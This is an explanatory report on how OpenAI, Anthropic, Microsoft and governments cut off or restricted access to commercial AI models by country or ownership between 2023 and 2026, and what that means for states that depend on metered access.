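# Country-level cutoffs of commercial AI models and what they show about the security of metered access

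## What is metered access, and who can switch it off?

Metered access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model means using it as an online service, paid for by use or by subscription, while the model stays on servers that the provider controls. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both sell their strongest systems this way. The arrangement lets a provider, or a government with power over it, cut off a person, a firm or a whole country. This happened several times between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI blocked traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024, Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled firms in September 2025, and in June 2026 a US government order cut off all customers' access to two Anthropic models for 18 days. These cases bear on how secure a country would be if it depended on AI that it could use only through somebody else's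 service.

### How a provider serves or blocks a request

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Suppose a firm in Lisbon has software that calls a model on servers in Virginia. The software sends a message through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which customers' programs reach the model. The message contains text, the name of a model and a key, a long string of characters that identifies the firm's account. In Virginia, the provider's software looks up the key, checks that the account is in good standing and may use that model, and passes the text to the machines that hold the weights. Those machines compute an answer and send it back as text, without sending any of the weights.

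The provider checks each request separately, so approval of one doesn't guarantee approval of the next. To exclude a country, the provider changes a rule on its own servers, and requests from that country start to return an error message. It doesn't have to recover anything or send anyone there. It can also withdraw one model and leave the rest available, so that the same API key works for one model name and fails for another.

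Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computers can run the model without asking the provider. A later ban may make that use unlawful, but it does not stop the model from running.

### The points at which a provider can exclude a country

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and any place not on the list is unsupported by default. Enforcing such a list is harder than writing it, because a provider has to infer from indirect clues where a request comes from and on whose behalf it is made.

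The simplest clue to a user's country is the IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. Databases match blocks of addresses to countries, so one rule can block a whole country. But the provider sees only the address of the last computer to pass on the request. A virtual private network (VPN) relays traffic through a computer elsewhere, so the provider sees that computer's address instead of the user's. Ordinary business software can have the same effect without any intent to deceive. If a company in Singapore builds a chatbot on the API, a user in Shanghai connects to the company's server, and the provider sees a request from Singapore. Because the provider can't detect such users by IP address, it relies on its contract with the company. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers to "offer access" outside the supported countries, which leaves customers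 to enforce the restriction on their own users.

Location checks can also block people they aren't meant to block. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers from supported countries may have trouble logging in when they travel, and that the error can persist after they return home. The first fix it lists is clearing the browser's cache and cookies, which suggests that the block relies on data stored in the browser as well as on the current IP address.

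Phone numbers are somewhat harder to borrow than addresses. According to OpenAI's help centre, phone verification is tied to creating an account's first API key. The help centre also has articles on internet-based (VoIP) numbers, which people can often get without living in the country whose prefix they carry. Even an ordinary number identifies only the country that issued it, not where the person holding the phone is, and one verification at sign-up does not show who uses the key a year later.

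A provider can use payment details to help check where a customer is, because a card number identifies the bank that issued it. OpenAI blocks customers who pay with methods from outside its supported countries. This check can expose a user whose VPN hides every other sign of their location. It misses anyone who has a card from a supported country or pays through a middleman, and it doesn't work on free accounts.

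Identity checks go further. To verify a person, OpenAI requires an original, physical government ID from a supported country and, on request, a selfie. It can ask organisations for a registered or operating address, a tax or registration number and official documents, which it may compare with public registers. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, and uses an outside firm, Persona, to collect and store the documents. These checks establish who opened an account and, for a company, where it is registered, but not who uses it afterwards. An ID is also not a reliable guide to location, since some people live outside the country that issued it.

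None of these clues exposes a Chinese company that buys access through a lawful subsidiary in another country, with a local address and bank account. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) set out to close that gap. It bars organisations controlled through ownership from an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. An ownership rule like this can reach customers who would pass every location check, but it depends on company registers and customers' disclosures because traffic doesn't reveal who a customer's shareholders are. A chain of holding companies or a stake just under 50 percent can defeat it.

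The last control point is the cloud company that resells the model. Anthropic offers Claude directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and since at least 2024 it has had separate terms for customers who use Claude through Google's Vertex platform. OpenAI's main reseller is Microsoft, once its exclusive cloud provider. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the two companies changed their contract in April 2026 for at least the third time since the start of 2025. A cloud company knows its business customers well, often from years of invoices. But its list of permitted customers may not match the model provider's, so a customer cut off by one company may still have access through the other.

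A determined individual can therefore get around a block, but a customer that has to act under its own name will find it fairly hard. A ministry or a hospital system cannot realistically run on borrowed phone numbers and other people's credit cards.

### What the contracts promise

Standard contract terms give customers little protection against a sudden stop. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company end the agreement without stating a reason after 30 days' notice. If Anthropic "reasonably believes or determines" that the law prohibits it from serving the customer, it may terminate "immediately with Notice". It may also suspend service because of an attack on the service, a breach of the usage or regional rules, a legal prohibition, "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services", or a decision by one of Anthropic's own vendors to cut Anthropic off.

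OpenAI's current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms. The May 2025 edition allowed OpenAI to suspend access if the law required it, if the customer broke the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if a "Security Emergency" made it necessary. ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of the 2026 text lists much the same three grounds, so they probably still apply, though the exact wording may differ.

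| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| The provider no longer wants the customer | 30 days' notice | No general right to leave mid-term; 30 days' notice before a renewal |
| The customer commits a material breach | 30 days' notice, with a chance to cure | 30 days to cure after written notice |
| The law forbids the service | Immediate termination, with notice | Suspension, without prior notice where reasonably necessary |
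| Other suspensions | "Reasonable efforts" at written notice, no fixed period | "Reasonable efforts" to warn beforehand, no fixed period |

The 30 days in the first two rows are the longest notice either company promises, and the promise does not cover legal prohibitions, the case that matters most for a country. Customers can also expect little compensation. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. In 2025, OpenAI capped its total liability, with a few exceptions, at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and excluded lost profits in most cases. It also listed "governmental action" among the events beyond its control for which it owed nothing.

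Both companies also make customers responsible for export compliance. Anthropic forbids customers from providing access where it is "prohibited under U.S. or other applicable international law". OpenAI's current text, as ConductAtlas captured it in August 2026, makes the customer "solely responsible" for ensuring that its use "complies with applicable trade laws, including sanctions and export control laws". Anthropic's European customers contract with its Irish subsidiary under Irish law, and a Dublin arbitrator settles disputes, but a change in US export law can still end the service at once.

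The contract also lets the provider change the list of supported countries. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to update its list "from time to time". Anthropic's contract incorporates its regional policy by reference, and Anthropic may change the terms with 30 days' notice, or immediately when the change responds to new law.

The US government has negotiated better terms. OpenAI's agreement for US federal agencies, which the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, drops the customer's own violations as a ground for suspending the service. It also limits any suspension to the time reasonably necessary and obliges OpenAI to keep performing during a contract dispute. But OpenAI can still suspend the service if "required to do so by law". This is a small risk for a US agency, whose own government makes the law in question, but a foreign ministry with the same terms would be exposed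 to the law of another state. And under the standard agreement of May 2025, a foreign ministry would not get the federal terms, because OpenAI gave government customers of any nation only the rights that all other customers have.

### Four parties that can end access

Contracts bind two parties, but four can end a country's access.

The provider can cut off access on its own judgment, as Anthropic did with its ownership rule. In a milder form, a company holds a product back from a market because it dislikes or fears the rules there. When Google opened its chatbot Bard to some 180 countries in May 2023, it left out the European Union. It postponed a planned June launch there after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not yet seen the company's privacy assessment, and Europeans got Bard in July. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle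 images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Meta distributes weights, so it was withholding licences rather than metered access, but the reasoning was the same. No regulator had banned either product, and the companies themselves chose to stay out because of the legal risk under European law.

A cloud reseller can cut off access without the involvement of the company that made the model. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, following press reports that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. This affected one military customer, not a whole country, but the customer was part of a friendly state and no government had ordered the cutoff. Vendors can also withdraw services from the model provider, which is why Anthropic's terms list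 a vendor's withdrawal among the grounds for suspension.

The provider's government can overrule the provider. In June 2026, the National Law Review reports, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and did not try to sort its customers by nationality. Sorting them would have been difficult because an IP address or a credit card does not reveal a person's citizenship, and an American firm's software may pass on requests from foreign staff without identifying them as foreign.

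Last, the user's own government can cut off access. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, partly on the ground that the company had no legal basis for collecting such data to train its models. The Garante could not switch off ChatGPT itself, but OpenAI complied by blocking it for users in Italy. The company restored the service on 28 April after making changes that the authority had asked for. A government can reverse its own order, so this is the one kind of cutoff that a country worried about dependence controls.

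Access lasts only as long as all four parties allow it, so an assurance from one does not stop the other three from cutting it off. The four do not have equal power. A provider can lobby against an order from its own government or challenge it in court, but it must obey the order while it stands.

### Cutoffs, refusals and partial losses

A cutoff ends access that users already have, whereas a refusal never grants it. Italians had ChatGPT in March 2023 and lost it in April, which was a cutoff. Bard's late arrival in the EU was a refusal, because EU residents had never had it. In both cases, Europeans could not use a chatbot that Americans could. But a cutoff disrupts firms that have built the service into their daily work, while a refusal spares them this disruption because they have made other plans from the start.

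Whether a block counts as a cutoff depends on whether users had access in practice, even if the rules did not allow it. China was never on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but developers there were using the API until the company began to block them in July 2024. For them that was a cutoff, though OpenAI was only enforcing an existing restriction.

Cutoffs also vary in how much they remove. A total cutoff removes everything a provider sells, but the June 2026 order removed only two models. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the National Law Review. A customer in that position can switch to the next-best model and get somewhat worse results, once it has checked that the substitute is good enough and that its own rules permit the switch. How much it loses depends on how much worse the substitute is and whether its rivals still have the better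 model. The difference may hardly matter for drafting letters, but it could matter a great deal for finding holes in a country's computer networks before an attacker does.

### The monopoly project and the dependent state

In all of these cases the customer could, in principle, have switched to another company, an older model, or published weights. The harder case is a monopoly project, a single national or international effort that alone has the most capable AI and decides who may use it. A dependent state uses the project's AI as a service and has neither the weights nor a vote on access. No such project exists today, and the companies in the cases above compete with one another. Under a monopoly project, fewer parties would probably decide who gets access, because a national project and its government might be the same body and might need no reseller. The dependent state could still block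 the service itself, as Italy did, but it would have no second provider to turn to if the project cut it off.

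## What did OpenAI block in July 2024, and what had been open before?

Chinese developers, unlike a dependent state, had other companies to turn to when OpenAI moved to shut them out in the summer of 2024.

### Fifteen days' notice

On 24 June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers whose accounts it believed had sent API requests from unsupported places. It said it would take further measures against API traffic from anywhere outside its list of supported countries, according to screenshots quoted in Lu's article *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The Chinese business news service Yicai Global reported on 25 June that the measures would start on 9 July. OpenAI named no country, but mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea were already missing from its list.

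Not all the recipients were in those places. In *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer described repeatedly asking customer support what their firm had done wrong. Support eventually explained that some of the firm's traffic, probably about 5 percent, had come from China, Hong Kong and Macau before 2 June. The traffic had passed through a Cloudflare Worker, a small program that runs on Cloudflare's network. The developer advised others to filter their users by location. They still did not know whether OpenAI considered the matter closed.

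The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2024) reported that developers in Spain and Switzerland, both supported countries, had complained of getting the same email. Another developer said he used the API only from a server in America and from Dnipro in Ukraine. When he asked OpenAI about the email, it sent him an automated apology, wrongly telling him that his region was unsupported. Some of these warnings may have been mistakes, and others may have gone to people whose software was relaying requests from China without their knowledge.

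### Access that OpenAI had tolerated

OpenAI had blocked Chinese users from the ChatGPT website since launching the chatbot in November 2022. Lu, citing Nikkei Asia, writes that Chinese regulators told Tencent, Ant Group and other technology companies in February 2023 not to offer ChatGPT to the public. In April 2023, some Chinese users reported that OpenAI had banned their accounts, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

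The API was easier to reach than ChatGPT. Lu writes that over the year before the notice, developers in China reported that they could call it without a VPN, from Chinese IP addresses that the ChatGPT website blocked. The calls sometimes failed, which suggested to Lu that OpenAI may have known where they came from. It is unclear why OpenAI let so many through. Landian News' *Some Developers Have Received Warning Letters* likewise described the API as less restricted than ChatGPT and sometimes available in unsupported regions.

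Many developers used VPNs or paid a router service instead of relying on this gap. A router service forwards many customers' requests to AI models, and usually costs less than a VPN and one's own OpenAI account. Developers already working through servers abroad told Caixin Global that they noticed no immediate change. Those Lu interviewed thought OpenAI had only made an existing barrier official.

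OpenAI went ahead with the block on 9 July, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. Nearly all the reporting concerns China. When the German technology site heise covered the emails in *OpenAI warns Chinese*, it did not know whether OpenAI had sent any to Russia, Iran or the other excluded countries.

The case shows that a provider can take away access it never granted. Chinese firms that had built products on the API lost a working service when OpenAI applied a rule it already had. OpenAI did not need to amend a contract, whereas shutting out a customer in Japan would have required it to end or suspend the account or remove Japan from its list of supported countries. The fifteen days' notice was probably a courtesy, since even OpenAI's later standard terms set no fixed notice period for suspending a customer who breaks the rules.

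The case is therefore strong evidence about tolerated access but weaker evidence about access under a signed agreement, because a state with an agreement could at least cite the provider's promise, and the provider would need grounds for ending the agreement.

### The missing explanation

OpenAI did not explain its reasons. Its spokesperson said only that the company was taking additional steps to block API traffic from unsupported regions. GZERO Media knew of no US or Chinese government action that had forced the decision, and called the decision "likely prophylactic". Other explanations published at the time were conjecture.

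One guess was that OpenAI was anticipating new US rules. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. In early May Reuters reported that the department planned export controls on closed AI models, whose developers keep the weights private, and members of both parties in Congress proposed the ENFORCE Act, which would give the department power over AI exports. Lu thought OpenAI might have "seen the writing on the wall". Yicai Global pointed to a Treasury proposal of 22 June, two days before the emails, but that proposal concerned US investment in Chinese technology and would not have stopped anyone in China from using an API.

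Other explanations involved security. In February 2024 OpenAI had closed the accounts of five state-affiliated hacking groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. Lu suggested that OpenAI might be signalling displeasure at Chinese hacking, and compared the block to Google's withdrawal of its search engine from China in 2010 after a cyberattack. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* linked the block to a recent OpenAI report on covert propaganda by state-backed groups from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. However, misuse alone can't explain which countries OpenAI blocked, because Israel is on its list of supported countries.

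A third possibility was distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs to gain some of its abilities. Lu raised the worry that Chinese companies were using OpenAI's outputs this way, but found little evidence that foreign adversaries were attacking AI systems through related methods. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped a coordinated campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to Exame's *Microsoft negocia US$ 500 milhões em IA com dona do TikTok* (2026). That announcement doesn't establish that the same concern led to the 2024 block.

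### The Azure route

Microsoft did not join OpenAI's block. On 25 June, the day many Chinese developers learned of the emails, Microsoft's official WeChat account published a guide to moving from OpenAI's API to Azure OpenAI, the version sold through Microsoft's Azure cloud. In July a Microsoft spokesperson said that nothing had changed for eligible customers in China and that OpenAI, as an independent company, made its own decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*. Microsoft gave the same answer about Hong Kong, where it had sold OpenAI's models since March 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*.

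Customers had to apply with their company's details or a work email address, and told Lu's sources that this was easy. The models ran outside China, although some press accounts said that customers got them from Azure China, a joint venture between Microsoft and the local data centre company 21Vianet. According to *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026 in The Straits Times, Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI keep the models out of data centres in China for fear of theft, so customers connect to facilities in places such as Singapore. Azure customers in China therefore also had metered access from abroad, but from a different seller.

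Microsoft could do this because its partnership with OpenAI lets it set its own policy on sales in China. Its licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032, Exame reports, but has not been exclusive since April 2026. Microsoft also had reasons to stay, since it had several data centre regions in China and sales targets to meet there, while OpenAI had no such targets. OpenAI still earned money from the customers it had turned away, because it was entitled to 20 percent of Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI’s departure*.

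Individuals soon lost this route as well, though companies kept their access. A developer told the news service Yicai that Microsoft's sales staff had promised in June that Azure OpenAI would meet no regulatory obstacles and that the company would resolve any compliance problems. Liu reports in *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China* that on 17 October Microsoft notified individual developers in mainland China that their service would end on 21 October. This gave them four days' notice, compared with the fifteen OpenAI had given. According to Feng, in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*, Microsoft's email cited "local regulatory requirements", so the pressure seems to have come from Chinese rules, not American ones.

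| Route from mainland China | Before 9 July 2024 | 9 July to 20 October 2024 | From 21 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| OpenAI's API, called directly | Unsupported, but often worked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Azure OpenAI, individuals | Open | Open | Closed |
| Azure OpenAI, companies | Open | Open | Open, at least until November 2026 |

For large companies, Azure has been a substantial substitute. By June 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, and for its AI work it mostly used OpenAI models. Tencent, Meituan and Ant Group were also significant customers. These claims come from unnamed people familiar with the business, and much of the spending supports the companies' expansion outside China. But Microsoft's sales chief told staff in July 2025 that Azure's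 AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory. That revenue in China had about tripled in the year to June 2025.

According to the Bloomberg report, OpenAI has also complained privately that Microsoft does too little to prevent distillation. Microsoft uses automated monitoring to catch customers who build competing products, but doesn't watch its Chinese customers any more closely than others. The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reports that in November 2026 ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly another $500 million, mainly on OpenAI models. CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* reports that on 18 November the US House committee on China asked Microsoft for a briefing, and that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said Microsoft should not sell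 AI tools to ByteDance.

More than two years after OpenAI's block, a large Chinese company could still lawfully buy OpenAI's models. Having a second seller protected the company from OpenAI's decision, but not from the US government, which could order both sellers to stop.

### Offers to stranded developers

Chinese AI companies began trying to win over OpenAI's customers within a day of the emails. Chen reports in *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* that Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, announced a "special migration plan" on 25 June with training courses and 150 million free tokens. Tokens are fragments of text that providers use to measure and bill for use. A third of Zhipu's tokens were for its main model, GLM-4, and the rest were for a lighter version. Alibaba offered 22 million tokens for its Qwen models. Baidu called its service "the hometown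 cloud" and made its flagship ERNIE model free for the first time. Tencent, SenseTime, Baichuan, Moonshot AI and 01.AI also made offers.

Free tokens solved only part of the problem, since switching models takes work and the new model has to be good enough. The claims about quality were loose. The Chinese technology outlet Leitech estimated that domestic models could replace OpenAI's in 80 percent of common uses, but did not make clear how it got that number. Zhipu had claimed in January that GLM-4 reached 90 percent of GPT-4's ability. Developers on social media seemed less convinced, and Lu pointed out that firms had until then put up with VPNs, middlemen and unreliable connections to keep using OpenAI, which suggests that they saw a real gap in quality.

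Many did switch. An executive at iFlytek, an AI company based in Hefei, said that calls to its API surged after OpenAI's block, although the executive was speaking to investors and Liu's report gives no figure. DingTalk, a workplace messaging service, was more cautious. It announced on 26 June that its platform would work with all large language models, and it had already connected seven Chinese ones. Having several models available would make it easier to replace any one supplier.

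### How OpenAI's list has changed

OpenAI has also opened its services to countries that it once excluded. Ukraine was one of the countries where ChatGPT was unavailable at launch. Sundries, a Ukrainian website, claimed that OpenAI had excluded all of Ukraine to avoid breaching sanctions on Russian-occupied Crimea, but this is weak evidence of the company's reasons. Vice reported that Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly appealed to OpenAI. His ministry also sent official letters, made calls and met the company's management, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine removed from list of countries where Chat GPT is not available*. Ukrainians got access on 18 February 2023, except in the territories that Russia occupied.

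According to Sundries, Afghanistan was also excluded in early 2023. In *Why is OpenAI API not supported in certain countries?*, a user on OpenAI's forum, abooodksa2005 (2023), complained that Saudi Arabia was too. OpenAI's list of supported countries now includes both. These changes all widened access, but they also show that OpenAI decides which countries to admit, since Ukraine's government could only request access.

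Press reports in June 2024 disagreed about how many countries OpenAI supported. Chen wrote "over 160", Yicai Global 188, and the South China Morning Post, in its report on Hong Kong, "over 188". OpenAI's list for its API, *Supported countries and territories*, had 188 entries in June 2026, so Yicai Global's figure is probably right for 2024 too. OpenAI's list for the chatbot, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, adds 20 territories such as Bermuda and Greenland.

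The API list covers all 193 members of the United Nations except Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Taiwan is on the list, Hong Kong and Macau are not, and Ukraine appears "with certain exceptions". In November 2026 OpenAI still warned that it might block or suspend accounts that used its services or offered them to others in an unsupported country.

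## How did Anthropic's 2025 rule reach firms outside China?

Until 4 September 2025 Anthropic, like OpenAI, restricted access by location. Its terms prohibited use in China, but not use by a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cites the Financial Times as reporting that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore are used to get around controls and acquire American technology.

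Anthropic closed this gap with its ownership rule, which covers organisations whose "ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported place, including those more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The Decoder reports that the rule took effect immediately and also applies to organisations that get Claude through a cloud company.

### Counting indirect ownership

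Suppose a company headquartered in Shenzhen owns 80 percent of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 70 percent of a Singapore software firm. Local investors own the rest of both. The Shenzhen company's indirect stake in the software firm is 80 percent of 70 percent, or 56 percent. Anthropic's rule therefore bars the software firm, even if all its staff and computers are in Singapore.

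If the holding company owned only 60 percent of the software firm, the Shenzhen company's indirect stake would be 48 percent, just under the threshold. But the Shenzhen company would still be in charge, because it could normally choose the holding company's directors, who could then use their 60 percent stake to choose the software firm's. Anthropic didn't explain whether it multiplies stakes like this or follows the chain of majorities. The choice probably makes no difference here, because Anthropic presented the 50 percent test as one example of control, not as its definition.

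The broader wording could also cover a firm in which a Chinese company holds 40 percent of the shares but most of the votes, or a firm owned by a Chinese provincial government rather than a company. This gives Anthropic a lot of discretion, so a customer can add up its shareholders' percentages and still not be sure what else Anthropic will treat as control.

The rule doesn't cover every firm with Chinese investors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* listed the portfolio companies of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among those cut off, but a start-up in which Tencent owns 10 percent and has no special rights should still qualify for Claude. An American-owned company in a supported country that employs Chinese citizens should also qualify.

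### Anthropic's reasons and the revenue it gave up

Anthropic argued that authoritarian countries can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if the companies are based abroad and their staff mean well. It said such companies could distill Claude, use it to build applications that end up serving a hostile military, and use it to compete worldwide with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies.

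The argument about legal compulsion explains why Anthropic judged customers by their owners rather than their conduct. Anthropic's announcement cited no case of a Chinese-owned customer passing anything to an army or a spy agency, but the argument doesn't require one, since a firm with a clean record could still be ordered to hand something over. For the same reason, a customer can't earn an exemption by behaving well. Competition is a weaker ground for a security measure, because it applies equally to a Chinese-owned company that does no military work, and because Anthropic gains when its rivals are weaker.

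An unnamed Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Many outlets repeated this single-source estimate without specifying the period it covers. Anthropic could afford the loss, since it announced that same week that it had raised $13 billion. *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reported that the company also expected to lose some business to rivals. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked for 15 years at international firms in China, thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest because large Chinese groups were already choosing Chinese models.

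### Firms that lost Claude

The best-documented case of lost access is Trae, a coding tool owned by ByteDance. Chang and Hsiao's *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models* describes it as based in Singapore. On 4 November 2025, two months after Anthropic announced the rule, users of Trae's international version shared an email telling them that the tool would no longer offer Claude. According to GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025), the company attributed the change to service adjustments and promised the same performance from OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Chinese models. KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models* (2025) attributes the removal to Anthropic's rule. Tencent's coding tool also dropped Claude, but GMT8 Press describes Anthropic's terms only as a possible cause.

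Trae's users lost access to Claude inside the tool regardless of their nationality. A programmer in Germany could presumably still buy Claude directly from Anthropic, so the rule made Claude less convenient for that person to use, while Trae lost a major part of its product.

Chinese AI companies again moved quickly to attract the customers who had lost access. Within hours Zhipu, which had tried to attract OpenAI's users in 2024, released a toolkit for moving from Claude to its GLM-4.5 model, with 20 million free tokens. It also claimed to offer three times the throughput of Claude's basic tier.

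Other Chinese companies kept using Claude. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Ant Financial had given employees corporate Claude accounts, which they used through a company intranet connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance didn't supply accounts, but it let engineers claim personal subscriptions as expenses, according to five employees cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Some companies had their foreign subsidiaries buy Claude through cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic reportedly moves tightens rules after Chinese firms bypass Claude ban* reports that these practices broke Anthropic's terms but no US or Chinese law.

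*Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (Wu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users to take a live selfie while holding a government-issued ID. Users could get this request when they tried certain advanced features or during routine account checks. Wu thought it would shut out people in China who had no passport and make older accounts more valuable. Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, confirmed that the company uses identity verification, among other methods, against unauthorised access. By July Anthropic was also looking for clues such as the time zone on a user's computer, and trying to shut down "transfer stations", services that relay requests from China through accounts abroad.

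These checks work better for enforcing a location rule than an ownership rule, because they don't show who employs the account holder or who owns the employer. For example, a ByteDance engineer living in Singapore could probably pass them.

In July 2026 Alibaba, one of the companies affected by the rule, banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. The ban followed reports that the tool contained hidden code that could flag users who were in China or connected with a Chinese AI lab. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic replied that the code was an experiment from March, meant to stop account abuse and distillation, and that stronger safeguards had since replaced it.

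### The 2024 and 2025 measures compared

| | OpenAI, July 2024 | Anthropic, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test applied | Where the request comes from | Who owns or controls the customer, in addition to the existing location rule |
| Notice | 15 days | None, though Trae kept Claude for two months |
| Who decided | OpenAI, with no known government order | Anthropic, with no law requiring it |
| Did lawful paying customers lose service? | Mostly no, since OpenAI's terms already excluded the places it blocked | Yes, including overseas subsidiaries that Anthropic's terms had allowed |

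Anthropic's 2025 rule introduced an ownership test. Servers abroad at first shielded some developers from OpenAI's 2024 block on China, but they would not help a company that Anthropic excludes because of its shareholders. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overlooks OpenAI's block when it calls Anthropic's decision the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

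The two measures also differ in whether the customers had broken the rules. Unlike the developers in China whom OpenAI blocked, a Singapore subsidiary that used Claude only in Singapore had met the provider's conditions. Anthropic called such access a way around its restrictions, but also wrote that the change made its terms "true to the spirit of our policies", which implies that the earlier wording had allowed it. Some subsidiaries were probably passing Claude on to colleagues in mainland China, which already broke the terms. The others lost the service because Anthropic added a condition that they could meet only by changing owners.

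This makes the 2025 rule stronger evidence than the 2024 block about the security of metered access. A customer can follow every term of its agreement and still lose the service when the provider changes the terms. Anthropic now promises 30 days' notice for most changes, which would delay the loss but not prevent it.

### Foreign banks in Hong Kong

Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase removed Claude from their Hong Kong offices in 2026 because Hong Kong has never been one of Anthropic's supported regions. The ownership rule was not the reason, since neither American bank is Chinese-controlled.

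Goldman Sachs bankers in Hong Kong had used Claude through an internal platform until the spring. After consulting Anthropic, the bank interpreted its contract strictly and concluded that its Hong Kong staff should not use any Anthropic product, according to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*. The bank reached this conclusion even though its chief information officer had said two months earlier that it was working with Anthropic on AI agents to automate internal work.

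JPMorgan followed in June, removing Claude from the models its Hong Kong staff could select. International firms had been able to use Claude in the city by negotiating global contracts and hosting the activity outside China, according to NDTV's *After Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase Blocks Anthropic Access For Hong Kong Employees*. The banks seem to have decided that the employee's location mattered more than the server's.

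JPMorgan's contract with Anthropic explains its decision better than the pressure from Anthropic and the US government that Semafor's *JPMorgan restricts Anthropic in Hong Kong* cites. The government had just ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, but Goldman had acted two months before that order, and JPMorgan removed all the Claude models, not just those two. A source quoted in FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models* (2026) also pointed to Anthropic's ban on using its models in Greater China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

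Goldman's Hong Kong staff kept access to Gemini and ChatGPT, perhaps using ChatGPT through Microsoft's Azure. In these offices, the customers themselves ended the service after rereading terms that Anthropic had apparently not enforced against them. A cautious institution may stop using a model as soon as its lawyers have doubts, well before the provider blocks access.

### Objections, and rivals that kept selling

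When asked about the ownership rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said he was not familiar with the situation, but that China opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of science, technology and trade. He did not address Anthropic's claim that Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with intelligence services.

Some commentators doubted that the rule would achieve much. The Decoder argued that it might have a real effect only once American companies could train models on far more computing power than Chinese companies could. Until then, it said, Chinese firms would probably rely on their own models. In *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, Lo (2026) made a related argument about the bank cases and the US order of June 2026. He predicted that most foreigners who lost American models would switch to "good enough" Chinese ones at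 a fraction of the price, making China's AI industry the winner.

Anthropic's executive had accepted that the company would lose business to competitors, but the company said the rule was still necessary. Ant and ByteDance later paid for accounts that broke Anthropic's terms, which they would have had little reason to do if Chinese models had served their engineers equally well. This also counts against the claim that Chinese companies hardly needed Claude. But Trae's switch shows that a product can carry on without Claude, at least while other American models are available.

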